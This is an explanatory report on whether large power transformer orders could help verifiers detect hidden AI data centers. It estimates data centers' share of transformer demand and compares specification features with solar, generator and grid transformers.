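# Can transformer orders reveal AI data centers? Telling them apart from renewable, grid and industrial demand

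## What large transformers do and why their orders might reveal AI clusters

Transformers raise or lower the voltage of alternating current in power grids. The largest are near the two ends of the transmission network. They raise the voltage at power stations for long-distance transmission and lower it again at cities, factories and other big consumers. These consumers now include data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) compares the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips to that of a small city.

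The transformers for such a site have to be ordered, often years before the chips arrive. Few factories can build them, the units weigh a hundred tons or more, and the order indicates roughly how much power the site is expected to draw. Transformer orders might therefore reveal large AI clusters early. But solar and wind farms, power stations, grid operators, smelters and cryptocurrency mines order large transformers too, so the orders are useful only to the extent that those for AI data centers can be told apart from the rest.

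### From the transmission line to the chip

Inside a transformer, two copper windings share a core of electrical steel. Alternating current in the first winding magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, and this changing magnetism induces a voltage in the second winding. The ratio of turns sets the ratio of voltages. To go from 230 kilovolts (kV) to 34.5 kV, the high-voltage winding needs about 6.7 turns for each turn on the low-voltage winding. Nearly all the power passes through, so when the voltage falls, the current must rise in proportion.

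Grids use three-phase power, for which $S = \sqrt{3}\,VI$, where $S$ is the power, $V$ the voltage and $I$ the current. Carrying 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) therefore takes about 250 amperes at 230 kV, 1,700 at 34.5 kV and 120,000 at 480 volts. Heat losses in a wire grow with the square of the current, which is why grids carry power over long distances at high voltage. In the United States, generators produce electricity at 5 to 34.5 kV and transmission lines carry it at 115 to 765 kV, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014).

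The MVA rating is the transformer's capacity. Engineers use volt-amperes instead of watts because current heats the windings whether or not it does useful work. The power factor is the share of volt-amperes that does useful work, and when it is near one, 1 MVA carries about 1 megawatt (MW). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts a data center with 5,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip used as a common yardstick) at about 6 MW. That is 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, so a fully loaded 100 MVA transformer could supply about 83,000 H100s.

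Agencies use different cutoffs for a "large" power transformer. The Department of Energy uses 100 MVA, while the U.S. International Trade Commission used 60 MVA in a trade case. Large transformers are custom machines. The department reported that the industry built about 1.3 units per design, and ARPA-E (2026), the U.S. government's energy research agency, still gives that figure. Customization helps show what a transformer is for, since the specification fits one customer's needs, but it also means there is no standard "data-center model" to look for.

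Normally, only the first step down from the grid requires a large transformer. This unit, the intake transformer, connects a large consumer's site to the transmission grid. *Dynamic Modeling of Transmission Networks, Grid-Following Inverters, and UPS-Based AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a typical chain, in which the first stage lowers 230 kV to 34.5 kV and the second lowers 34.5 kV to 480 V. The model uses a nameplate rating of 250 MVA, with 60% of the power going to computing equipment, 30% to cooling and the rest to other loads. On a real site, the second stage consists of many small transformers spread around the buildings.

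After that, power electronics convert the supply. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces it through backup systems and rack power units, which convert it to direct current at about 48 volts. The voltage then drops to about 12 volts at the boards and about 1 volt at the chip. Newer designs distribute 800-volt direct current inside the building, and some replace the small transformers with electronic ones that run straight from medium voltage. Neither change removes the intake transformer. The part of the chain specific to AI is therefore several conversions downstream of the intake transformer, whose order an outsider might hope to see.

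### One order, from specification to energization

Suppose a developer plans a 200 MW campus and wants intake transformers from 230 kV to 34.5 kV. Because the site needs a grid connection, records of the project exist before any transformer maker learns of it. Song and colleagues describe how the developer notifies the grid operator, the operator clarifies the plan, and the two negotiate an agreement. The operator learns the size and location of the load early and will usually know what kind of customer is applying. Some requests are speculative, though, and operators have begun to screen their queues for multiple applications.

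The developer, its engineering contractor or the local utility then writes the specification, depending on who will own the substation. It gives the transformer's ratings, voltages and winding connections, among much else. Only prequalified makers may bid. The Department of Energy describes prequalification as an audit of production and quality control plus an inspection of the factory, and says it can take several years. The purchaser sends the specification to the qualified makers, and each designs a transformer to meet it and quotes a price. Several firms may therefore hold the details of a project even though only one will build the transformer, and a verifier who counted inquiries instead of contracts would count the same campus several times.

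Very little information about transformer orders is public. Except for a few municipal utilities, U.S. utilities do not announce the winning bidder or the price, and bid terms normally require all parties to keep the details secret. Seeing the manufacturers' order books would require either their cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

Once the contract is signed, the maker reserves a slot in its factory schedule, completes the design and buys steel and copper. Workers stack the core, wind the coils, dry the insulation, fit everything into a steel tank and test the finished unit. The maker knows the buyer, the delivery address and every electrical detail, but it doesn't need to know what the electricity will run, because an intake transformer works the same whether its 34.5 kV side feeds servers or an arc furnace. It may still learn the use from the buyer's name or from something a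 salesperson has heard.

Shipping a large transformer lets more people learn about the order. The Department of Energy lists a 300 MVA unit from 230 to 115 kV at about 170 tons, and its largest listed unit at 410. These loads need special transport, so hauliers and port staff learn the weight and destination, as do customs officers if the unit crosses a border. Units for U.S. sites often do, and NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report from the council that advises the U.S. government on infrastructure, treats dependence on foreign-made large transformers as a national security risk. At the site, crews install the unit, the developer and the grid operator run connection tests, and the operator allows energization. By then, a satellite could have photographed the substation.

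### Why the order might come early enough to matter

Watching orders is appealing mostly because of that timeline. In 2014 the Department of Energy called a wait of more than 20 months extended. More recently, an executive at Hitachi Energy, a large transformer maker, told the trade publication Utility Dive that transmission-scale units take three to six years. The same article cites a much shorter range from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, 80 to 120 weeks for larger transformers. Song and colleagues estimate that a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build.

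How much warning an order gives depends heavily on which of these is right. If the building and transformer are to be ready together, a transformer with a six-year wait has to be ordered four and a half years before an 18-month build starts. With an 80-week wait and a three-year build, the order comes almost a year and a half after construction starts, when the site is already visible from above and the order gives no early warning.

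Transformer orders are also appealing to monitor because a handful of suppliers is easier to watch than thousands of building sites. The Department of Energy counted only six power transformer plants in the United States in 2010, which met about 15% of national demand for units of 60 MVA and above. Four more plants opened or expanded between then and 2013, but ARPA-E still lists the small number of domestic makers among its concerns. Imports met most of the demand, however, so having few American factories does not mean there are few suppliers. China also has its own power transformer industry, and a state that wanted to hide a site would presumably order from domestic makers if it could.

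### What proposals for verifying AI agreements say

The people who have thought hardest about finding hidden AI clusters study how states could verify an agreement to limit AI development. Their lists of verification methods have included supplier records from early on. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data and financial intelligence among ten methods. It describes looking for a surge in imports of AI chips "or other critical components" beyond what a region's declared sites could use. Its worked example is chips, and transformers are covered only as "other critical components".

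*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists "information from data center suppliers", both public statements and private documents, as a way to find hidden data centers, because such sites contain many specialized components besides chips. Supplier information is one of 15 supplementary mechanisms in the paper, which describes them as either too narrow to settle any part of the verification problem or clearly possible to circumvent. According to the paper, these mechanisms can still help indirectly, because a state that evades one may have to involve more people, any of whom could talk. For example, a state that hides a data center under water must hire one of the few companies that know how to build one.

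*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) later examined that example and found that the most effective way to detect such a project is to watch the few firms that make pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Watching suppliers works best in cases like this, where there are also few customers. Transformers also have few suppliers, but they have many more customers, and orders from customers other than AI data centers produce false alarms.

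Scher and colleagues would track the supply chain through the sales records of chip makers and server makers, without using transformers. Power enters their plan later. Substations and transmission lines are easy to see from space, and inspectors would visit a site with anomalously high consumption. The plan briefly addresses the look-alike problem. Aluminum smelters and desalination plants need comparable power lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data center. This may well be practical for smelters, but it handles false alarms without reducing their number.

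Scher and Thiergart are the most skeptical about using power to find AI clusters, and argue for tracking chips first. A prohibited training run could be split across twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, and a state could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. Each site would draw 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. A site that size could normally connect to the local distribution network, so all twenty sites, with 100,000 chips between them, might be built without an order for a large power transformer.

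They also point to existing power supplies, including some 500 data centers with more than 10 MW of capacity and at least 100 U.S. naval reactors. A cluster that moves into an existing supply may not need a new transformer either. A data center inside a power plant, one of the evasions that Wasil and colleagues mention, might not need an intake transformer at all, because generators produce power at roughly the voltage that a data center distributes internally.

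The clue also weakens over time as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that holds over a three-year wait for a transformer, the power needed for a given amount of computing falls to about a quarter. They still conclude that an agreement should monitor data-center construction along with chips, and say that focusing on data centers may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to hide, as in domestic regulation.

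None of these proposals tests whether transformer records can distinguish AI data centers from the makers' other customers. This gap isn't due to which proposals are discussed here. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories before estimating the limits of detection, and no category covers the records of power-equipment suppliers. The claim that transformer orders could reveal AI clusters is therefore plausible but largely unexamined. Examining it requires specifying what the orders are supposed to show and comparing them feature by feature.

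### Two questions and two uses

Showing that an order is for a data center takes different evidence from showing that the data center runs AI. Ratings, voltages and the number of spare units may help separate a data center from a wind farm. They are much less likely to separate a hall of AI chips from a hall of ordinary cloud servers, because the difference lies downstream of the transformer. Scher and Thiergart cited a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center power served purposes other than AI. The AI boom has dated that figure, but it shows that correctly identifying a data center can fall far short of showing that it runs AI.

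What counts as a good enough answer depends on the use. An analyst who wants to know how fast a country is building AI capacity needs a total, and totals forgive mistakes about individual orders as long as the error rates are known. Take an invented case. Of 1,000 orders, 100 are for AI data centers. A test flags 80 of those 100, and also flags 90 of the other 900. The analyst sees 170 flags, more than half of them false positives. But if she knows that the test catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, she can solve for the true number $D$:

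$$170 = 0.8D + 0.1(1000 - D), \quad \text{so } D = 100.$$

A mediocre test has given the analyst the correct data-center total. She could also use an average to work out how much of that total is for AI, multiplying it by AI's estimated share of data-center load. She could use data centers' share of transformer demand, which varies by market, as a check.

An inspector looking for one undeclared site gets much less from the same test. He can't use averages to decide which of the 170 flags to pursue, and 90 of them lead to solar farms and factories. The site he wants may be among the 20 that the test missed. Worse, the 80% catch rate comes from buyers who had no reason to disguise their orders. Someone hiding a cluster can copy the specification of a smelter or substation transformer, or have a utility place the order. The catch rate for such buyers could be close to zero even if the test works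 well on everyone else.

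## How much transformer demand comes from data centers

The example of the analyst and the inspector assumed that one order in ten was for an AI data center. The true share is uncertain because manufacturers report dollar values instead of the number of transformers, combine transformers with other equipment, and rarely break down their customers in detail. Growth figures and company disclosures can still narrow the share to a range.

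### Growth since 2019

US demand for power transformers has grown 116% since 2019, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits*. Demand for distribution transformers, the smaller units that serve streets and single buildings, grew 41%. The consultancy attributes this growth to rising electricity consumption, more planned clean-energy projects and aging equipment. Its explanation includes data centers only as part of electricity consumption, which had risen 7% since 2020 after a decade of slight decline.

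Demand for generator step-up transformers grew much faster, by 274% between 2019 and 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie figure that pv magazine, a solar trade publication, reported in May 2026. In the article, AI data centers come first among the causes of the boom. That can be only partly right for step-up units, since data centers that take their power from the grid don't buy them. Step-up demand evidently includes units for solar and wind farms, because Wood Mackenzie expected cuts in clean-energy support to change its outlook. The share of the boom that came from step-up units also depends on their share of demand in 2019. If that were, hypothetically, a quarter of combined demand for step-up and substation transformers, step-up units would account for 44% of the growth since.

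In August 2026, Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* put the growth of the market for power transformers above 10 MVA at nearly 300% since 2020. The difference from 116% probably comes from prices, which rose by roughly 80% in five years, according to pv magazine. If a market quadruples in dollars while prices rise 1.8-fold, its volume grows by about 120%.

*Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports a Wood Mackenzie forecast that data centers will make up 40% of the US power equipment market by 2030, up from less than 2% at the start of the decade. Their purchases would grow from $20 billion to $65 billion, which implies a total market of about $160 billion. But that market includes switchgear (the breakers and switches that connect and isolate circuits) and much other equipment, so the 40% can't serve as a base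 rate for large transformers.

### What the makers disclose

The most precise numbers come from GE Vernova (2026), a power-equipment company. Its Electrification segment booked about $6.3 billion of orders in the second quarter of 2026, of which $2.7 billion, or 43%, came from data centers. For the first half of the year, data centers accounted for $5 billion out of $14 billion, or about 36%. In all of 2024, the segment booked only $600 million of orders from large data centers, according to Utility Dive. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, puts its equipment backlog at $42.2 billion after the third quarter but doesn't break it down by customer.

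But Electrification sells far more than transformers, including switchgear, whole substations and HVDC equipment. A narrower figure is available for Prolec GE, a transformer maker that GE Vernova half-owned and has since bought outright. Data centers' share of Prolec's sales grew from 10% in 2024 to nearly 20% in 2025, Utility Dive reported. This is the closest figure to a share for transformers alone, but it still isn't the one an inspector would want, because Prolec makes distribution transformers as well as large ones.

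Hitachi Energy's share is much lower. Data centers brought in less than 10% of its revenue in October 2025, and the company aimed to exceed 10% by 2030, according to its *Q&A Summary* (2025) from an investor day. Timing explains part of the gap. GE Vernova's percentages are for new orders, while revenue comes from orders placed earlier, sometimes by years. In Toyo Keizai's *Nobody Saw It Coming* (2026), Hitachi Energy's chief executive describes a backlog of more than $50 billion with over six years of visibility. He also says data centers used to need 10 to 30 MW, and nobody expected them to start asking for 500 MW or 1 GW. Revenue will take years to reflect that change. Geography probably matters too, since North America is now the largest part of GE Vernova's Electrification backlog.

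Other manufacturers disclose less. Siemens Energy mentioned strong data-center expansion when it announced record orders for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, but did not give data centers' share of its grid business. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that the company plans to expand its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030. The plan shows confidence in demand but does not identify which customers the demand comes from. Siemens, a separate company, took around €6 billion of data-center orders at its Smart Infrastructure business in nine months, but that business mostly sells low- and medium-voltage equipment for buildings and local networks, so the figure is of little use for estimating demand for large transformers.

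The public evidence of data center demand for the Korean makers is a contract rather than a percentage. HD Hyundai Electric announced an agreement worth up to 1.12 trillion won to supply an unnamed technology company's US data centers. Fazal (2026), in *Transformer Orders in 2026*, cautions that the agreement covers circuit breakers and distribution equipment as well as transformers, and that a framework agreement's maximum value is not the value of the equipment delivered.

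All these shares also depend on who counts as a data-center customer. About 20% of GE Vernova's contracted gas turbine capacity is for data centers, and 80% is for what the company calls traditional customers. A utility that buys turbines to supply a new data center would presumably count as traditional. Transformer figures have the same ambiguity, because utilities buy many of the transformers needed to supply data centers.

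### Why units, MVA and dollars give different shares

Suppose a 1 GW campus buys 1.5 MVA of intake transformers per megawatt, to have some spare capacity. If each unit is 250 MVA, it needs six. The small transformers around the buildings are mostly pad-mounted, meaning they stand on concrete pads in locked steel boxes. At 2.5 MVA each, the campus needs 400 of these, not counting spares. The six large power transformers are then about 1.5% of the units the campus buys but 60% of the MVA.

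This is why a forecast that data centers will need thousands of pad-mounted units a year can't be used to estimate demand for large transformers. For example, 5,000 units of 2.5 MVA can serve 12.5 GW. If all of that capacity went to new campuses like the one above, they would also need 75 large transformers. If it went to small sites that connect to the local distribution network, they might need none.

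Unit counts can mislead even when no data center is involved. Hitachi Energy mentions one framework agreement for over 20,000 transformers over eight years. That is more than 2,500 a year, so nearly all of them must be small. Very large transformers often come as three single-phase units that work together, so an order for 30 units may mean ten three-phase transformers.

Dollar figures have a different problem, because most of what a data center spends on electrical equipment goes to equipment other than transformers. GE Vernova estimates that it can currently sell about $300 million of Electrification equipment per gigawatt of data center. Fazal lists an Indian grid operator's order for 30 single-phase transformers of 500 MVA each at about 7 billion rupees, or roughly $5,000 per MVA at 90 rupees to the dollar. At that price, the campus's 1,500 MVA of intake transformers would cost about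 $8 million. Smaller units cost more per MVA, and US prices are higher, but even at five times the Indian price the transformers would cost $40 million, or 13% of the $300 million.

Dollar shares may also become an even less reliable measure of transformer demand. GE Vernova is developing medium-voltage backup systems and solid-state (electronic) transformers, and expects its new products to double or triple what it can sell per gigawatt. If that happens, data centers' share of its orders could rise sharply even if they order no additional intake transformers.

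MVA is the best of the three measures for estimating computing capacity because it tracks power, but it counts the same power more than once. Power bound for a server may pass through a step-up transformer at the power station, a grid transformer between two transmission voltages, and an intake transformer at the campus. One site in Louisiana shows how much a data center's share of transformer demand depends on which of these are attributed to it.

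### Meta's Louisiana campus

Meta is building a 2 GW AI campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana. The state's regulators approved the power projects for it in August 2025. *Louisiana Greenlights Massive Power Projects for Meta Data Center* (Broehl, 2025) lists three gas-fired units totaling 2.25 GW, at least 1.5 GW of solar, two utility substations, six customer-owned substations and eight new 230 kV lines. One of the gas plants is at an existing power station site in St. Charles Parish, at the other end of the state.

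The utility substations lower the voltage from 500 to 230 kV. In June 2025, the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, broke ground on one of them, the 55-acre Smalling Substation (Entergy Louisiana, 2025). It will connect the campus to the grid, and Meta is funding all of it. The substation's transformers will probably appear in a maker's order book as grid transformers at standard transmission voltages bought by Entergy, like any other utility purchase.

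Transformer ratings for the whole project aren't public, so the table estimates them roughly from the power figures. It assumes 1.5 MVA per megawatt at both layers of substations, 1.15 at the gas plants and 1.1 at the solar farms.

| Site | Likely buyer | Power (MW) | Transformers (MVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six customer-owned substations | Meta or its contractor | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Two utility substations | Entergy | 2,000 | 3,000 |
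| Three gas-fired units | Entergy or its contractor | 2,250 | 2,600 |
| Solar farms | Entergy or solar developers | 1,500 | 1,650 |
| Total | | | 10,250 |

Direct orders, those for the campus's own substations, make up 29% of the total. Adding the utility substations brings the share to 59%, and the remaining 41% is for generation. So for each MVA that an outsider might trace to Meta by name, the project could require more than two MVA of orders that look like ordinary grid, power-station and solar orders.

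How much of this to attribute to the campus depends on what would have happened without it. Smalling is an easy case because Meta is paying for all of it. The gas plants are nearly as easy, because regulators approved them as part of an agreement to serve Meta. The solar farms are more doubtful, because Meta wants them to match its electricity use with renewable energy, but the campus could physically run without them. Some might also have gone ahead for other customers.

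In March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced an expansion of the project that would add seven gas plants totaling over 5,200 MW, up to 2,500 MW of solar, and about 240 miles of 500 kV lines, all at Meta's expense, according to the Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement*. Regulators still had to approve the gas plants. On the same assumptions, the new gas plants and solar farms would need about 8,700 MVA of transformers, not counting those at the campus or along the new lines.

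All of these induced orders count toward an estimate of how much AI is adding to transformer demand, but they are less useful to an inspector looking for the data center itself. Flagging Smalling's transformers would bring her close to the campus. The step-up transformer in St. Charles Parish would instead lead her to a power station that also supplies homes and refineries.

Hyperion's power arrangement is one of several that data centers use. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), a study by the US research institute RAND, examines which electrical equipment AI data centers need and how supply-chain weaknesses could limit the US grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. It distinguishes three kinds of project: in front of the meter, where the data center buys power from the grid; behind the meter, where it has generation on its own side of the connection; and off-grid, usually as a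 temporary measure until a connection is ready. The arrangement also affects how many transformers a project needs. A grid-connected campus can lead to orders all the way back to the power station, as in Louisiana. An off-grid site, like a data center inside a power plant, may not need any large transformers.

### A rough estimate for the United States

Let $G$ be the data-center capacity added each year in gigawatts, $r$ the MVA of intake transformers per megawatt, $i$ the induced MVA per megawatt, and $B$ all the large-transformer orders that have nothing to do with data centers, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA, or thousands of MVA). Then

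$$\text{direct share} = \frac{Gr}{Gr + Gi + B}, \qquad \text{share with induced orders} = \frac{Gr + Gi}{Gr + Gi + B}.$$

The range for $G$ comes from a Department of Energy finding, cited by the US think tank America First Policy Institute, that major projections of added data-center demand by 2030 range from roughly 35 to 108 GW. Spread over five years, that is 7 to 22 GW a year. The low value of $r$, 1.2, allows for a little spare capacity, and the high value, 2.0, allows for two complete sets of transformers. The low value of $i$, 0.5, describes a country where most new data centers use existing power stations and substations, and the high value is Louisiana's 3.6.

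$B$ is the weakest part of the estimate, because manufacturers and consultancies publish growth rates and dollar values instead of MVA. It has to be built up from assumptions. If the US adds 35 to 65 GW a year of power stations, solar and wind farms and batteries for reasons other than data centers, these need 40 to 75 GVA of transformers. Replacing a fleet of perhaps 3,000 GVA every 40 to 60 years takes another 50 to 75 GVA a year. Grid expansion and industry might add 20 to 50 GVA, though that range is little better than a guess. The total is 110 to 200 GVA a year.

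| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center capacity added per year (GW) | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| Intake transformers per MW (MVA) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Direct orders (GVA) | 8 | 21 | 44 |
| Induced transformers per MW (MVA) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Induced orders (GVA) | 4 | 21 | 79 |
| Unrelated orders (GVA) | 200 | 155 | 110 |
| **Direct share** | **4%** | **11%** | **19%** |
| **Share with induced orders** | **6%** | **21%** | **53%** |

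The low and high columns combine extreme values that probably won't occur together. Two facts favor the upper half of the direct range. Prolec's share had already reached nearly 20% in 2025, and GE Vernova's data-center orders more than doubled afterwards. Buyers are also ordering now for sites that will open in two to four years, when yearly additions may be larger. But some new data centers connect to the distribution network and buy no large transformer, which lowers the estimate. For the US in 2026, roughly 10 to 20% seems reasonable for direct orders, and perhaps 20 to 40% with induced orders. The direct share is probably lower worldwide, as Hitachi Energy's revenue suggests.

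These figures cover data centers of every kind. If two thirds of the new data center capacity ran AI, a direct share of 15% would mean that AI data centers accounted for 10% of the MVA. Their share of orders could differ from their share of MVA, since a campus may buy ten units in one contract while a utility replaces its transformers one at a time.

The data center share also varies widely by supplier. US utilities have largely avoided Chinese transformers since an earlier federal ban, while data centers have been buying them to shorten the wait, especially at 100 MVA and above, according to Wood Mackenzie. A large Chinese-made transformer bound for a US site is therefore much more likely than average to be for a data center. That may change because Executive Order 14420 bans bulk-power equipment from China and certain other countries. When Wood Mackenzie analyzed the order, it was still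 unclear how its definition of bulk power would apply to data centers.

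## Ratings, voltages and windings compared with solar, wind, power-station and grid units

If data centers directly place only 10 to 20% of large-transformer orders, a useful test has to exclude most of the other orders. The specification is the obvious place to start because the maker needs one for every unit. Five real projects give an idea of how well specifications can distinguish data-center orders from the others.

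The first is Edsall, a substation that the utility Dominion Energy Virginia proposed in Fairfax County. Case documents published with the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Hearing Examiner's Ruling* (2024) give three reasons for building it: a data-center customer that wants 176 MW, load growth in the surrounding area, and reliability standards. So Edsall's transformers are only partly for a data center, and the buyer is a utility. The second project, a 672 MVA substation in Indiana, is a clearer case because it supplies only two data centers, according to *Designing a reliable high-voltage power supply for two data centers*, a project page from the engineering firm Salas O'Brien.

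The other three documents cover transformers that resemble data-center units but serve other uses. *Foxtrot Solar One-Line Diagram* (Nathan, 2023) gives a preliminary design for a 100 MW solar farm in Missouri. JEA's *Technical Specifications* (2026) is a tender from the city utility of Jacksonville, Florida, for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power station's output to transmission voltage. Greenville Utilities Commission's *Advertisement for Bid* (2023), from North Carolina, is for an autotransformer, a type whose two voltages share part of one winding.

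| | Edsall | Indiana substation | Foxtrot Solar | Gas-turbine step-up | Grid autotransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies or connects | Data center and local area | Two data centers | Solar farm | Power station | Two transmission voltages |
| Units | 4 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rating of each (MVA) | 84 | 56 | 108/144/180 | 450/600/750 | 120/160/200 |
| Voltages (kV) | 230/34.5 | 138/34.5 | 161/34.5 | 230/24 | 230/115 |
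| Winding connection | Not given | Not given | Wye/wye, buried delta | Wye/delta | Wye/wye, buried delta |
| Tap changer | Not given | Not given | On-load | Off-load | On-load |
| Main power flow | From grid | From grid | To grid | To grid | High to low voltage |

The two data-center projects have no winding details, so for those lines the closest comparison is with units that utilities buy for ordinary loads.

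### Ratings

The three figures in a rating such as 108/144/180 MVA are for the same transformer with different amounts of cooling. The first applies when oil and air circulate naturally, the second with one set of fans running, and the third with two. Each set of fans typically adds a third of the base rating, so comparing one unit's base rating with another's top rating can introduce an error of two thirds of the base rating.

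A transformer's rating also depends on how hot its windings may run. Greenville's autotransformer can carry 200 MVA if its windings may run 55°C hotter than the surrounding air, and 224 MVA if they may run 65°C hotter. The same 12% increase probably explains the odd-looking data-center ratings of 84 and 56 MVA, which are 12% above 75 and 50. Middle Tennessee Electric, a utility that buys two standard designs for its substations, lists the larger one at 60 MVA, or 67.2 MVA with what looks like the same allowance. The data-center units therefore seem to be ordinary utility sizes.

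A search for transformers rated at least 100 MVA, the Department of Energy's cutoff, would miss both data-center projects. Lowering the cutoff to the trade commission's 60 MVA would still miss all twelve Indiana units, even though their combined capacity is nearly that of one of JEA's gas-turbine units. Other data centers use larger transformers. JE Dunn's *Confidential Data Center Substation*, a builder's project page, describes one substation with two 150 MVA units and another with two 120 MVA units.

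Solar and wind farms use transformers in the same range of ratings. Entergy Arkansas' *Appendix 1 to BOT Scope Book* (2024), a set of rules for developers who build renewable projects for the utility, recommends a 69/92/115 MVA collector transformer for a 100 MW project and a 180/240/300 MVA unit for a 270 MW project. For projects of 100 MW or more, the top rating is 1.11 to 1.15 MVA per megawatt. At that ratio, one of Edsall's transformers would suit a solar farm of about 75 MW.

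Foxtrot's ratio is much higher, at 1.8. The diagram labels its transformer "Safe Harbor Design J", which suggests that the developer bought a stock design early to qualify for a tax credit instead of one sized for this farm. If so, an apparently oversized transformer is poor evidence that a cautious data-center owner ordered it.

### Voltages

The high-side voltage mostly reflects which transmission line is nearby, so it is a weak clue to the customer. The low-side voltage is more useful. A low side of 115 kV means the power needs another large step down before it can enter a building. Utilities buy many such units to link parts of their grids. Fayetteville Public Works Commission's *Two 230/66KV Autotransformer 134.4/179.2/224 MVA at 65C* (2026) is one example, and BidNet Direct, a website for public tenders, lists another, for a 240/320/400 MVA unit that steps 230 kV down to 115 kV. Excluding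 these units removes many false positives, but it also removes grid transformers that a utility buys because of a data center, such as those at the Smalling Substation in Louisiana.

Power-station units have a low side that matches the generator, for example 18 or 24 kV at JEA's plant. Collector transformers are harder to exclude because their low side is 34.5 kV, the same as at Edsall and the Indiana substation. A solar farm collects power from many small units, while a data center distributes it to many small units. Foxtrot has 27 inverter stations, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, raise it from 630 volts to 34.5 kV and send it by cable to one large transformer. At a data center in Temple, Texas, Burns & McDonnell (2023) built a 138-34 kV substation that sends power out to 100 small transformers. Both kinds of site use 34.5 kV because it keeps the cables thin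 and is about as high as standard medium-voltage equipment goes.

A maker's order book would show the same overlap. Virginia Transformer's newsletter, *CURRENT* (2026), presents a selection of recent units. Two of them have top ratings of about 83 MVA and 34.5 kV low sides, so they closely match Edsall's. The selection includes solar, utility, and oil and gas customers but only one data center, so at least one of the two units must be for another kind of customer.

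Not all data centers use 34.5 kV. JE Dunn's 150 MVA units step down to 24.9 kV, so a rule that required 34.5 kV would miss them. A rule that accepted anything from 12 to 35 kV would include them, but also JEA's 24 kV generator units. Telling the two apart requires the next line of the specification.

### Winding connections

A three-phase transformer has three windings at each voltage. In a wye connection, one end of each winding connects to a common neutral point, which engineers can ground. In a delta connection, the three windings form a triangle with no neutral. If either side of the transformer is a delta, current that returns through the ground can't cross to the other side, so engineers use deltas to keep ground faults from spreading.

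Two tenders from Fayetteville's utility show how winding connections distinguish generation from load. *PWC2425077 Rebid* (2026) is for step-down units with a 67 kV delta and a 13.09 kV wye. *Continuous 37.34 MVA at 65° C Generator Step-Up Transformer (GSU)* (2022) is for a unit with a 67 kV wye and a 13.8 kV delta. The voltages are almost the same, but the connections are reversed because in each case power enters through the delta and leaves through the grounded wye. JEA's units follow this pattern, as does a 345/13.8 kV step-up unit in another tender on BidNet Direct. A delta on the low-voltage side is therefore strong evidence of a generator, and would distinguish JEA's 24 kV units from JE Dunn's 24.9 kV units if JE Dunn's have the usual wye.

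Collector transformers don't follow the pattern. Entergy Arkansas requires a grounded wye on both sides plus a buried delta, a third winding whose terminals stay inside the tank. Foxtrot's diagram shows the same arrangement in European notation, "YNyn0 + d11 (buried)". The capital letters describe the high-voltage side, Y and N stand for wye and neutral, and the numbers give the phase shift in steps of 30 degrees. Wind and solar farms need the high-side ground because they can keep feeding a faulty line briefly after the grid disconnects from it. Without a ground, the voltage on the healthy phases could then rise by up to 73%. The buried delta gives unbalanced currents and some distortion a closed path to circulate in, and it supplies no customers.

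So a delta on the high side suggests a load transformer rather than a collector or generator unit. A wye on the high side is weaker evidence against a load, because a utility can order a load transformer with two wyes and a buried delta, and a data center that runs its own generators alongside the grid may need a grounded high side for the same reason a solar farm does.

Autotransformers are easier to exclude because they are very unlikely to be data-center intake units. An autotransformer's two voltages share a winding, so it needs less copper and steel than a normal transformer, but the saving shrinks as the voltages get further apart. Stepping down from 230 to 115 kV saves about half of the winding capacity. Stepping down from 230 to 34.5 kV would save only 15%, and would leave a direct electrical connection between the transmission line and the site's own cables.

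### Tap changers, impedance and insulation

A tap changer adjusts the voltage by changing how many turns of a winding are in use. An off-load tap changer works only when the transformer is switched off and typically has five positions from −5% to +5%. An on-load tap changer works while power is flowing. Entergy Arkansas's version covers ±10% in 32 steps, each of which changes a 34.5 kV output by about 216 volts.

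On-load tap changers keep the supply to customers steady as the grid's voltage drifts during the day. Generators and solar inverters can regulate their own voltage, so their transformers often lack them. JEA specifies off-load taps, Entergy Arkansas prefers them for collectors, and Prolec GE's *Collector Step-Up Power Transformer* (2024) lists them as standard, with on-load switching as an option. But Foxtrot has an on-load tap changer, and so does Fayetteville's generator unit. Grid autotransformers commonly have them too.

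Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of data-center intake units have an on-load tap changer and 60% of all other large transformers do. The feature is then 1.5 times as common in data-center orders as in the others, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If one order in ten is for a data center, finding a tap changer raises the odds that a particular order is for one from 1:9 to 1.5:9, or from a probability of 10% to about 14%.

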